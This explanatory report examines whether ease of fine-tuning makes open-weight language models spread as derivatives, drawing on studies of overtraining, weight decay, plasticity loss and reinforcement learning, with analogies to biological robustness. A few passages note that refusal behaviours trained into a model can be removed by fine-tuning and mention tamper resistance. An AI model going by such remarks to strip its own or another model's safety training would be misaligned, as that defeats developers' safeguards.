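# Fine-tunability as a fitness trait among open-weight AI models

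## What is a base model, and why might ease of modification be a fitness trait?

Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight AI model. These parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output, and a mid-sized language model has several billion of them. Developers who need a model for a particular job, such as summarising court filings or chatting in Portuguese, rarely train one from scratch. They modify an existing open-weight model, called the base model, and the modified model they publish is called a derivative.

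Some base models may be easier to modify than others. A model's fine-tunability is how much it gains on a new task for a given amount of training, and how little it loses on other tasks. If developers choose base models for this property, easily modified models will have more derivatives, much as animals with a useful trait have more offspring, and models that are harder to modify will become rarer. This matters for safety because laboratories usually train some behaviours into a model on purpose before releasing it, such as refusing to help build weapons, and a model that is easy to modify may lose these behaviours easily too.

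### From pretraining to open weights

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, they split a very large body of text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and gradually adjust the network's parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to each token given the ones before it. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but does not reliably do what a user asks. In instruction training, developers train the model further on sample requests with good answers, and often on rewards that reflect how people or other models judged its answers. Much of a chat model's manner and most of its refusals come from this stage.

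Laboratories often publish both a pretrained version of a model and an instruction-trained one, and developers often reserve the phrase "base model" for the first. Many people also build on instruction-trained models, so this report uses "base model" for any model from which someone makes a derivative, and "pretrained-only model" for one that has had only pretraining.

Companies keep the weights of closed models on their own servers and offer the public access through chatbots and paid interfaces. The weights of an open-weight model are a public file, though its training data and code may remain private. Most of these files are on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that the site has more than two million public models. It describes individuals and small groups who adapt, compress and redistribute other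 people's models as now steering much of what ordinary users can run.

### Four ways to make a derivative

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data or rewards. It may change every parameter, usually only slightly, and it produces a full-sized model with the same architecture as the original.

An adapter is a small set of added weights that the developer trains while the original weights stay fixed. The usual method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). In place of a large *d* × *d* weight matrix *W*, LoRA uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* is *d* × *r*, *A* is *r* × *d*, and *r* is much smaller than *d*. With *d* = 4,096 and *r* = 8, *W* holds about 16.8 million numbers, while *B* and *A* together hold 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. This is why a hobbyist with one graphics card can adapt a model that took a laboratory thousands of them to train. The course notes *Model Publishing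 & Model Cards* (2026) advise beginners to publish the adapter rather than a merged full copy, and to state the exact base model and revision, because the adapter is of no use without that model.

A merge combines the weights of two or more models into a single model. In the simplest form, the developer averages the corresponding weights without any training. This normally requires models with the same architecture and works best when they descend from a common ancestor.

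Quantization stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision so that it runs on smaller hardware. Seven billion parameters take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each; at 4 bits they take up 3.5, which fits on an ordinary laptop. A person who quantizes a model wants its behaviour to stay the same, so a quantized copy is evidence that people want to run the model, not that it trains well.

A single lineage can pass through several kinds of modification. The French company Mistral AI released Mistral 7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, in 2023. An independent developer known as l3utterfly published a derivative named mistral-7b-v0.1-layla-v4. Hugging Face's documentation page *Model Cards* gives an example of a merge whose two parents are this model and another community model, InfinityRP-v1-7B. Someone else may then quantize the merge for use on a phone, by which point several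 developers have modified the weights that Mistral AI paid to train.

According to the same page, a publisher names a new model's parent in a field called "base_model" on the model's description page. The site then infers whether the new model is a fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantized copy, or the publisher can specify this. Because the record relies on publishers to declare parentage, a derivative whose publisher leaves the field empty is counted as having no parent.

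### Selection and fitness for things that do not breed

Natural selection is the process by which variants that survive and reproduce better than others become more common. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave the best-known list of its requirements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, his 1970 version requires that individuals differ from one another, that these differences go with different rates of survival and reproduction, and that parents and offspring be correlated in how much each contributes to later generations. Darwin explained natural selection by comparing it to the work of breeders, who choose which pigeons or cattle will have young. Breeding fits AI models better than natural selection does, because people choose which models to build on.

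Fitness is, roughly, reproductive success. Orr (2009), in *Fitness and its role in evolutionary genetics*, warned that biologists have used the word for subtly different things, including individual fitness, absolute fitness and relative fitness. Relative fitness is the useful notion for models, and a base model's fitness is the number of derivatives that developers make from it, relative to other base models. If model *i* has *dᵢ* derivatives and the average among comparable models is *d̄*, its fitness is *dᵢ*/*d̄*, so a model with a fitness of 2 has twice the average number. Comparable models are ones that compete for the same developers, unlike an image generator and a language model released two years apart.

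An open-weight model can be said to reproduce even though it is a file that does not copy itself. Genes do not copy themselves unaided either. Richard Dawkins defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) compares the cell's copying machinery to a photocopier, which does all the work while we attend only to the page. Selection does not need exact copies, only offspring that resemble their parents to some degree in the trait that matters. It does need parentage. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, pointed out that heritability and fitness presuppose that we know which organism is the parent of which. He calls things such as viruses, which multiply using machinery that is not their own, "scaffolded" reproducers. An open-weight model is one of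 these, and its scaffold consists of developers, their computers and their reasons for copying it.

*Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* describes an experiment on small networks that, unlike open-weight models, copy themselves. The researchers set the rule for success in advance. A network's fertility depended on its accuracy at a classification task, and its fitness also included the probability that its offspring would be working networks. Nobody has set such a rule for open-weight models, so researchers have to find out which traits lead to more derivatives.

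If "easy to fine-tune" meant "often fine-tuned", the claim that easily fine-tuned models have more derivatives would be true by definition and explain nothing. An article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how "the fittest reproduce most" can become circular in the same way, using C. H. Waddington's description of the fittest individuals as those most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation. Researchers therefore need to measure fine-tunability separately, in training runs, before comparing it with derivative counts.

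Offspring can also be counted in several ways. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, describes the family of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. The family had 147 models over five generations, but only two of Granite's direct derivatives, both fine-tunes, had derivatives of their own. Granite's count is 5 if we include only direct fine-tunes, 18 if we add direct quantized copies, and 146 if we include all descendants. Biologists have the same difficulty, and the philosophers Alex Rosenberg and Daniel McShea, in a passage that appears in *Values in evolutionary biology*, noted that grand-offspring are sometimes the better measure. For a claim about fine-tunability, fine-tunes and adapters are the most informative count, because somebody had to train them.

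### Robustness and evolvability

Wagner (2007), in *Robustness and evolvability*, called a biological system mutationally robust if its function or structure persists after mutations in its parts, and evolvable if mutations in it can produce heritable variation in its traits. Selection can then act on that variation.

Wagner worked with RNA, a chain molecule that folds into a shape. A chain of 30 units has 90 neighbours that differ from it in exactly one unit, since each unit can change to any of three others. If 60 of the 90 fold into the same shape as the original, the chain's robustness is two thirds, and at most 30 new shapes are one mutation away. If 80 kept the shape, at most 10 new shapes would be one mutation away. By this count, greater robustness means less evolvability. Wagner argued that the count applies to a single sequence, and that the robustness of a sequence is a different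 quantity from the robustness of a shape, which a great many sequences may share. Robustness is also not always a burden. In *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms*, simulated organisms that evolved under high mutation rates became more robust as a direct result.

The biological analogy is loose but useful for AI models. The weights correspond to genes, the model's behaviour to an organism's traits, and a round of fine-tuning to a burst of mutation. But natural mutations arise regardless of what the organism needs, whereas a developer chooses training data to change the model in a particular way. Laufer and colleagues found some evidence of this in the descriptive data that publishers attach to their models. Two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random copying errors would be expected to produce the opposite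 pattern, so the researchers concluded that the changes have a direction.

Fine-tunability has two parts, acquisition (learning the new behaviour) and retention (keeping the abilities the developer did not want to change). A model that learns legal drafting in an hour but loses its ability to do arithmetic has good acquisition and poor retention.

### The claim in four links

The idea that an open-weight ecosystem selects for changeable models is a chain, and each link could hold or fail on its own:

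1. Models differ in fine-tunability.
2. Developers notice the difference and choose by it.
3. The chosen models leave more descendants and shape the next releases.
4. Models that hold their traits firmly therefore lose ground.

To show that some models are easier to modify than others, researchers have to fine-tune several on the same data, with the same method and amount of computation, and record what each gains and loses. The differences must be larger than the variation between repeated runs of one model, and they must hold across tasks. If the models that do best on medical questions do worst on computer code, there may be no general trait for developers to select.

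Evidence of why developers choose a model is harder to get. A high derivative count shows only that many picked it. They may have done so because it scored well on a public test, its licence allowed commercial use, it fitted on their hardware, or a tutorial used it. Hugging Face's 2026 survey treats the ways its members build on models as a reflection of "popularity and usability", and ease of training is at most part of usability. Better evidence would come from developers' own accounts of their reasons, or from cases where two models have similar ability, size, licence and release date but differ in how well they train.

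Evidence for the link about descendants must include tests of the derivatives themselves. The philosopher Samir Okasha observed that a trait can go with having many offspring, and parents can tend to pass it on, without the trait spreading. Suppose base models A and B are easy to fine-tune and C is hard. A has ten derivatives, all hard to train further, B has one that is easy, and C has one that is hard. Easy models have more derivatives on average (5.5 against 1), and only an easy model has produced an easy derivative. Yet two of the three parents are easy to train, and only one of the twelve derivatives is. Okasha's condition is that the number of offspring a parent has must covary positively with the average character of those offspring, and in this example it does not.

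A chosen model could also matter by influencing later releases. Laboratories usually pretrain a new model for their next release rather than build on hobbyists' derivatives, so whatever passes between releases goes through people, who see what the community adopted and repeat it. This is a kind of inheritance, though without parent and child in the ordinary sense. Some philosophers would allow for it; Papale (2021), for example, proposes conditions for selection that require only differences in fitness and inheritance at the level of the population, not reproduction. Evidence for this route would be a laboratory that changed its training because of what fine-tuners wanted, or a rise in fine-tunability across releases that general progress does not explain.

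Testing whether models that resist modification lose ground, whether the resistance is deliberate or accidental, requires comparing them with otherwise similar models that don't resist it. The resistant models should attract fewer derivatives and become scarcer over time because of their resistance. A model that is both weak and hard to train is weak evidence, since its poor performance could also explain its decline. The result also depends on how success is measured. A model that millions of people run unmodified may have few derivatives, which would make it unfit by the definition above but successful by most others.

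### Two meanings of "robust"

The phrase "hold their traits firmly" in the last link can mean two different things. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write discharge letters. If the model learns the task and still translates French and adds up columns of figures as well as before, its general ability is robust. The nearest usage in biology is in *Degeneracy*, where robustness often means that high-level traits such as fitness persist under variable conditions. If the laboratory that developed the model trained it never to state a drug dose, and it still leaves doses out after fine-tuning on thousands of letters that include them, the model is robust against a particular change. When a laboratory deliberately builds in such resistance, so that later training does not easily remove a chosen behaviour, the property is called tamper resistance.

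For the hospital, these two meanings of "robust" are nearly opposite. Robust general ability is retention, one of the two parts of fine-tunability, so a developer who selects for fine-tunability also selects for it. Resistance to a change that the developer wants is a failure of acquisition, the other part. If "robust" means general ability, the fourth link is backwards, and firm models should become more common. If it means resistance, the link is plausible, but only for developers who want to change the protected behaviour. A company that adapts the same model to sort invoices may never try to change the rule about doses, in which case the resistance matters only if the method that protects the rule also makes the model slower to learn everything else.

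## What makes one base model easier to fine-tune than another?

Two models of the same size, with similar scores on public tests, can respond very differently to the same fine-tuning. Much of the difference comes from the length of pretraining, the settings the developers chose and the text they used. To isolate the effect of one such choice, researchers have to pretrain many versions of a model that differ only in that choice. This is expensive, so most of the evidence comes from small models.

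### Measuring acquisition and retention

To measure fine-tunability, researchers fine-tune a model on one task, then test it on that task to measure acquisition and on unrelated tasks to measure retention. For retention, they compare the scores with the same model's scores before fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) call these in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. When they fine-tuned models to follow instructions, they measured acquisition with AlpacaEval, an automated test of how well a model answers everyday requests, and retention with ten standard tests of reasoning, common sense and knowledge.

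Very small models do badly on such tests however they are trained, so the team measured their perplexity instead. A perplexity of 20 means that a model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones, so lower is better. Perplexity on unseen text from the new task measures acquisition, and perplexity on general web text, like that used in pretraining, measures retention.

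Researchers define good acquisition in different ways. Suppose fine-tuning raises model A from 60 to 75 per cent on a medical exam and model B from 40 to 70. B has gained twice as much, but most developers would choose A because it ends with the higher score. Some researchers instead measure how quickly errors on the new task fall during a fixed amount of training.

The result also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. At a low rate the model may barely learn the task, and at a high rate it may learn the task but lose many of its other abilities. The best rate differs between models, so a fair comparison requires tuning it for each one. Researchers usually pick the rate that gives the best score on the new task, regardless of how much the model forgets.

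Fine-tuning runs with identical settings can give different results. *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (Luo, Wang and Tang, 2026) divides the uncertainty about a run's outcome into two parts. One depends on how well the model and the data suit each other, and watching the run does not remove it. The other comes from the randomness of training and shrinks as the run proceeds.

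### Longer pretraining can make a worse starting point

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that pretraining on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a given amount of computation. Labs now use far more, because extra text improves a small model without making it more expensive to run. Meta pretrained the eight-billion-parameter Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens, almost 1,900 per parameter.

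Springer and colleagues tested whether the extra text also helps people who fine-tune the model. They used OLMo-1B, which has about one billion parameters. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published checkpoints, or copies of the model saved at many points during pretraining. The team fine-tuned a range of these checkpoints on Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations with human judgements of the answers, and tuned the learning rate for each one.

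Before fine-tuning, checkpoints with more pretraining scored better on every test. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining scored up to 3 per cent lower on AlpacaEval than the checkpoint with 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. It did no better than a checkpoint with 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of its pretraining brought no benefit to someone who wanted to fine-tune the model. The figures are averages over three fine-tuning runs.

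The team also trained the checkpoints to answer questions about images. In this case, acquisition kept improving with longer pretraining, but retention got worse. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the fine-tuned model lost so much that longer pretraining lowered its final score. A developer who tests only the new task will miss this loss.

Springer and colleagues call the effect "catastrophic overtraining", though the loss is only two or three per cent. In OLMo-1B it began beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens. They did not find it in OLMo models with seven billion parameters, whose pretraining they could follow up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, against roughly 3,000 for the smaller model, so the larger models may be immune or may not have reached the point where the damage starts.

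### Why sensitivity can outrun ability

The OLMo checkpoints all came from one pretraining run, in which the learning rate fell over time, so later checkpoints differed from earlier ones in learning rate as well as in the number of training tokens. To remove the learning-rate difference, the team pretrained its own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens of web text, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run.

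They then damaged the models by adding random noise to their weights. If *θ* stands for all the weights of a model, the damaged model is *θ* + *ε*, where *ε* is noise drawn from a bell curve. The team scaled the noise to the spread of the weights before pretraining, and a number *γ* set its overall size. Because the noise is unrelated to any task, a model's response to it shows how sensitive the model is to weight changes in general.

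For noise of a fixed size, the rise in perplexity was larger the longer the model's pretraining had lasted. The undamaged model, meanwhile, kept improving, but by less and less. These invented numbers show how the two trends combine:

| Pretraining tokens | Perplexity before noise | Rise caused by noise | Perplexity after noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 40 | 2 | 42 |
| 20 billion | 32 | 4 | 36 |
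| 40 billion | 28 | 7 | 35 |
| 80 billion | 26 | 12 | 38 |

From 10 to 20 billion tokens, the model improves by 8 points and the damage grows by only 2, so the damaged model improves too. From 40 to 80 billion, the model improves by 2 points and the damage grows by 5. The model with the most pretraining is the best before noise is added, but not afterward. A graph of the last column is U-shaped, and Springer and colleagues found the same shape in their measurements. With more noise, the bottom of the U came after less pretraining.

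Fine-tuning might have behaved differently from noise, because the training data determine the directions in which it moves the weights. The team fine-tuned the same small models on mathematics, computer code, question answering and text classification, first at fixed learning rates. Again, models pretrained for longer lost more general ability, and the loss eventually outweighed the benefit of the extra pretraining. Higher learning rates, which move the weights further, had the same effect as more noise.

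A developer could respond by using a lower learning rate on a model that has had more pretraining. Whether this works depends on how quickly the best learning rate for the new task falls as pretraining gets longer. If it falls quickly, the model can learn the task with smaller weight changes, and both acquisition and retention improve. If it falls slowly, acquisition may improve while retention gets worse. If it doesn't fall at all, both get worse. After tuning the rate on six datasets, the team found that long pretraining eventually harmed retention on four and acquisition on two. A rate below the best one could sometimes protect the model's general ability, or at least postpone the harm, but the model then learned the new task less well.

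They also worked out the mathematics for a much simpler network, which multiplies two matrices together to learn a linear relationship. Such a network learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength *σ* reduces the pretraining error by *σ*². But the network now stores the feature in weights that noise can disturb, and this adds about 2*dγ*²*σ* to the error, where *d* is the width of the matrices. The net change is at least

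(2*dγ*² − *σ*)*σ*

Suppose that 2*dγ*² is 1.5. A feature of strength 4 removes 16 units of error and exposes the network to 6 more from noise, so it is worth learning. A feature of strength 1 removes 1 unit and exposes the network to 1.5, so once the noise arrives, the error is higher than if the network had not learned the feature. The same is true of every later feature, since each is weaker still.

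Fine-tuning works similarly in this network. If the new task needs the feature at strength *σ*′, fine-tuning moves it from *σ* to *σ*′ and adds (*σ*′ − *σ*)² to the error on the original data. A feature that the network never learned stays at zero during fine-tuning, so its error on the original data stays at *σ*². Learning the feature in pretraining therefore leaves the fine-tuned network better at its original task only if (*σ*′ − *σ*)² is smaller than *σ*², so the new task must need the feature at less than twice its original strength. Penalising large changes during fine-tuning delays the damage but worsens performance on the new task. A linear network is very different from a language model, so the proof shows only that longer training can have this effect in principle. The evidence that it does in language models comes from the experiments.

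### Weight decay and the wrong measure of a good model

A laboratory can also make a model easier to fine-tune without shortening its pretraining. Han, Bordt and colleagues studied one common setting, weight decay, in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026). Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step by subtracting *ηλθ* from the weights *θ*, where *η* is the learning rate and *λ* is the decay strength. If *η* = 0.001 and *λ* = 0.1, this shrinks the weights by 0.01 per cent per step. Many laboratories use *λ* = 0.1 by default.

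The researchers pretrained five groups of models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, using the Llama-2 and OLMo-2 designs, and varied only *λ* within each group. They trained four groups on 20 tokens per parameter and the fifth on 140. They then fine-tuned the models on twelve tasks: six that require step-by-step reasoning, five on language and common sense, and one that trains a model to answer harmful requests safely. They define plasticity as how well a model performs on a task after fine-tuning on it, so their measure covers acquisition but not retention.

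Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text at the end of pretraining (perplexity is the same quantity on another scale). For each group, the table gives the *λ* that produced the lowest pretraining loss and the *λ* that produced the best reasoning after fine-tuning.

| Model group | Tokens per parameter | Best *λ* for pretraining loss | Best *λ* after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
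| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The clearest conflict is in the last row. The model's pretraining loss was 2.6088 with the default *λ* of 0.1, 2.6208 with 0.3, and 2.7064 with 1.0, where perplexity was about 10 per cent higher than the default's. Yet the models trained with 0.3 and 1.0 were both noticeably better than the default model after fine-tuning, so a laboratory that compared only pretraining losses would have released the least adaptable of the three.

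Models with lower pretraining loss usually performed better after fine-tuning, though Han and colleagues call even these correlations only suggestive, since each group had ten or fewer models. The advantage of higher weight decay held across both model designs and all task types, and it remained when the pretraining learning rate or the fine-tuning settings changed. This is some evidence that fine-tunability is a general trait, since models that were better at learning medical reasoning were also better at learning to answer common-sense questions.

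It is less certain why weight decay helps. The team found that simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations could more easily identify whether a film review was positive, or which topic a news article covered, when weight decay was stronger. Fine-tuning may then have less to do, because the relevant information is already in a usable form. Strong weight decay also simplified the matrices that determine which earlier tokens a model attends to, and it narrowed the gap between the model's error on its pretraining text and on new text. The researchers offer these as possible explanations. They also warn that for very large models with very long pretraining, a lower pretraining loss may matter more than plasticity.

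### Does size protect a model?

Results from the seven-billion-parameter OLMo models suggest that larger models can take more pretraining before they become harder to adapt. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tried to measure how much more in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*. They trained models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each. They repeated this cycle up to 48 times, using new text each time.

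At the end of each cycle, they copied the model and trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, a language not in the cycle. They recorded the copy's error on Vietnamese throughout this training and used the area under the error curve as their score. A small area means the error fell early. They then discarded the copy, so the Vietnamese never influenced the model itself. This score measures only acquisition, and only for one new language.

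At first most of the larger models learned Vietnamese faster after each cycle, because what they had learned from other languages carried over. Later every model became slower. The two smallest declined from the second cycle on, and the model with 83 million parameters only after the seventh. From these turning points the researchers estimated the amount of training at which a model starts to lose plasticity:

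*T* = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × *P*^0.8269

Here *P* is the number of parameters (excluding the table that turns tokens into numbers) and *T* is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. A model with ten times as many parameters can train on 6.7 times as much text before the decline, so a laboratory that increases text in proportion to parameters will eventually reach it.

For a model with one billion parameters, the formula gives about 1.8 trillion tokens, close to the 2.5 trillion at which OLMo-1B began to fine-tune less well. For seven billion parameters it gives about 9 trillion, which is consistent with there being no effect at 3 trillion. For eight billion it gives about 10 trillion, but Meta trained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion. If the formula held at that size, Llama-3-8B would already have been past its most adaptable point when it was released.

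There are good reasons not to rely on this extrapolation. Eight billion parameters is about 25 times the size of the largest model in the experiment, and two of the eight models sat well off the fitted line. The differences were also small, and the largest model's Vietnamese score improved by only a little over 1.5 per cent at best. Laboratories don't normally pretrain on one language at a time, so the researchers also trained three of their smaller models on a mixture of all eight languages. These lost plasticity too, although the one with 27 million parameters took longer to fall below its starting level (475 billion tokens, against 320 billion with separate languages).

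Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did not find the cause of the decline. As training went on, the weights tended to grow and many units became nearly inactive, including more than 95 per cent of the units in one layer of the 53-million-parameter model. But none of these changes matched the timing of the decline in every model. They used the default weight decay of 0.1 throughout and suggest that higher values might help, citing the weight-decay experiments. Nobody has yet tested whether stronger weight decay postpones the decline in these models.

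### Why Qwen models responded to reinforcement learning and Llama models did not

The experiments so far fine-tuned models on example texts. Developers also fine-tune with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In early 2025 many groups used this method to teach small models mathematical reasoning. It worked well on Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and poorly on Llama models, although both families are popular bases for derivatives.

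*OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared two base models with about three billion parameters each, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. Both were trained on the same problems with the same algorithm and 16 attempts per problem. Qwen improved substantially on tests from primary-school arithmetic to competition problems, and its correct solutions grew steadily longer. Llama barely improved, and it got worse on the arithmetic test GSM8K. It tended to begin with a final answer and then repeat itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit.

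To find out what Llama lacked, the team gave it extra training before the reinforcement learning. Mid-training, as this stage is called, continues pretraining on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. They changed one ingredient at a time, with 20 billion tokens in each run:

- Mathematical web pages that a language model had cleaned up helped a great deal. Another popular collection of mathematical web pages, FineMath-4plus, hardly helped, and the repetition continued.
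- Long worked solutions, with self-correction and backtracking, improved the results further but made the reinforcement learning unstable. The team fixed this by changing the prompt and raising the limit on answer length in stages.
- Short worked solutions helped only after the team added a small share (1 per cent) of ordinary instruction-following conversations.

More mid-training also helped. The models mid-trained on 70 and 100 billion tokens scored about the same on math tests before reinforcement learning, but the one with 100 billion did better afterwards.

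The final recipe used 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text, followed by 20 billion tokens in three versions with long solutions, short solutions or both. This mid-training raised Llama-3.2-3B's score on GSM8K from 30 per cent to between 56 and 64 per cent before any reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the long-solution version matched Qwen2.5-3B, and the other two came slightly behind. The long-solution version had the lowest average of the three on the team's four main tests before reinforcement learning, so a developer who chose by those scores would have picked one of the others.

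The result shows that Llama's difficulty was not permanent, but removing it took 220 billion tokens of further training, much more than a hobbyist could afford. Nearly all the tests were mathematical, so they do not show whether the new models kept Llama's other abilities, such as translation. This narrow focus may explain why further training helped Llama but harmed OLMo-1B. Wang and colleagues chose text close to the task and tested that task, whereas the OLMo developers gave their model more of the same general text, and the fine-tuners then tested a broad set of abilities.

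### Leaked test questions or a good match?

Another possible explanation for Qwen's success is that its pretraining text contained the test questions. Suspicion grew after Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random, which shouldn't teach a model anything. Another team then found signs of leakage in Qwen models and argued that it accounted for most of the improvement.

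Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested this by showing models the first part of a question and checking whether they could complete it word for word. After seeing 60 per cent of a question from MATH500, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 21 per cent of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 4 per cent. On a set from a 2023 competition, the figures were 34 per cent and zero. Neither model could do this for Operation, a set of puzzles that require applying newly defined mathematical symbols.

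The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on both models with correct and with random rewards. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. SynLogic is a collection of artificial logic puzzles.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen, correct rewards | Qwen, random rewards | Llama before | Llama, correct rewards | Llama, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 |
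| Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 |
| SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 |

Both models gained from random rewards on Operation, where neither had seen the questions, so the effect does not require leakage. Wu and colleagues propose that it depends on the match between model and task. They measure this match by giving a model several attempts at each problem and counting how many problems it solves at least once. If it already solves many, reinforcement learning mostly makes an existing skill more reliable, and even poor rewards can do that.

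Their experiment is better evidence on the claim about random rewards than on the question about Qwen. The questions Qwen remembered may still have inflated its gains in mathematics, and a developer with private problems might see a smaller improvement. The two models also differed in more than family, since the Qwen model was only pretrained and the Llama model had already had instruction training. Neither explanation accounts for the SynLogic result, where Qwen gained twice as much as Llama from correct rewards even though both models started close to zero and the researchers classed both as poorly matched to the task.

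Later work has clarified why the match matters. With 16 attempts per problem, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time will solve 56 per cent of problems at least once. A model that succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time will do so on fewer than 2 per cent, and where every attempt fails, the usual algorithms have nothing to reinforce. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models to produce a particular line from a film, a task whose difficulty they could control. Qwen2-7B, which already produced the line about 3.5 per cent of the time, learned the task after a delay, but Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5 per cent, never did. Reinforcement learning succeeded quickly when the researchers first trained a model to make the line more likely, and failed when they first trained it to avoid the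 line.

Clay and colleagues argue that even when the match is poor, a model can still learn a behaviour it almost never produces if the reward gives partial credit, for example for how closely a sentence resembles the target. They also explain why random rewards can help on a narrow set of problems that the model usually gets right. Most of the rewards fall on right answers and make them even more likely. On a broad mixture of prompts, random rewards reinforce everything at once and the model gets worse.

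Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) could rule out leakage completely in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* because they generated all the training data themselves. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on artificial arithmetic problems of two to ten steps. Reinforcement learning on problems in this range made the models more likely to succeed on the first attempt, but did not increase the number of problems they could solve at least once in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 steps, just beyond the range, did increase that number.

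They also tested whether a model could transfer its arithmetic to stories of a kind that was rare in pretraining. Reinforcement learning did not help if these stories made up 0.1 per cent or less of the pretraining text, but at 1 per cent it helped even on the hardest problems. A modest amount of the right text in pretraining can therefore determine whether reinforcement learning helps a model, which is consistent with the effect of mid-training on Llama. In the same study, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 per cent on the hardest problems, with the same total computation.

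The extra text can come from the model itself. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to solve about 7,000 school problems in up to 64 different ways, such as working backwards or splitting the problem into parts. They then trained the model on only the correct solutions. After reinforcement learning, it solved 2.9 percentage points more of the MATH500 problems within 64 attempts than a copy without this preparation, and 6.6 points more on a harder competition from 2025.

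Their explanation is based on how confident a model is in its next token. When a model gives one token a probability of 99 per cent, a single reinforcement learning update changes that probability by an amount proportional to 0.01², or 0.0001. When it divides its probability evenly among four tokens, the figure is ¼ × ¾, or about 0.19. A model that always begins a solution the same way therefore changes very slowly, and exposure to several ways of solving a problem makes it more responsive. This also weakens the idea that the Llama family is inherently resistant to reinforcement learning.

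Fine-tunability thus has a general part and a part that depends on the task. Weight decay improved results on every type of task Han and colleagues tried. How well a model responds to reinforcement learning depends much more on its earlier training data. A developer working on mathematics in 2025 had good reason to prefer Qwen, but on the symbol puzzles in Operation, Llama-3.1-8B was far ahead before training and Qwen2.5-7B was slightly ahead afterward.

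### Robust weights and adaptable models

In the experiments with added noise, the models that suffered most from random changes to their weights also lost the most during fine-tuning. Random weight changes are the closest equivalent in a neural network to random mutations in genes, so a model that keeps its abilities under noise has something like the mutational robustness that Wagner described in RNA. Robustness and adaptability go together here because a developer can move the weights of a robust model further without destroying what it already knows. This improves retention and leaves room for a higher learning rate and better acquisition. Quantization also changes every weight slightly, so the same sensitivity might matter to people who compress models as well as those who train them.

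The link between sensitivity to noise and difficulty of fine-tuning is a correlation, and it comes from varying only the length of pretraining. Longer pretraining might increase both through separate mechanisms. A stronger test would check whether, among models with the same amount of pretraining, those less sensitive to noise are easier to fine-tune.

It is also uncertain how far the link extends to the models that most people use. Springer and colleagues ran the noise tests on models with at most 90 million parameters, and they found the losses after instruction training in a one-billion-parameter model but not in seven-billion-parameter models. The weight-decay experiments went up to four billion parameters and the plasticity experiments up to 314 million. The largest open-weight models have a trillion or more, so any claim that the link holds for them is an extrapolation.

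A model can be robust to random changes in its weights and still change quickly when a developer fine-tunes it. A language model has millions or billions of weights, so a random change will almost never point in the direction that would teach it to write legal briefs or to stop refusing requests. Fine-tuning finds that direction and moves the weights along it.

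## Does robustness to mutation help or hinder adaptation in living things?

Small language models that tolerate random changes to their weights seem to be easier to adapt. Biologists have studied for much longer whether tolerance to genetic mutation helps organisms adapt, and they have not settled the question. In some experiments robust organisms adapted faster than fragile ones, and in others they adapted more slowly.

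### Why robustness looks like an obstacle

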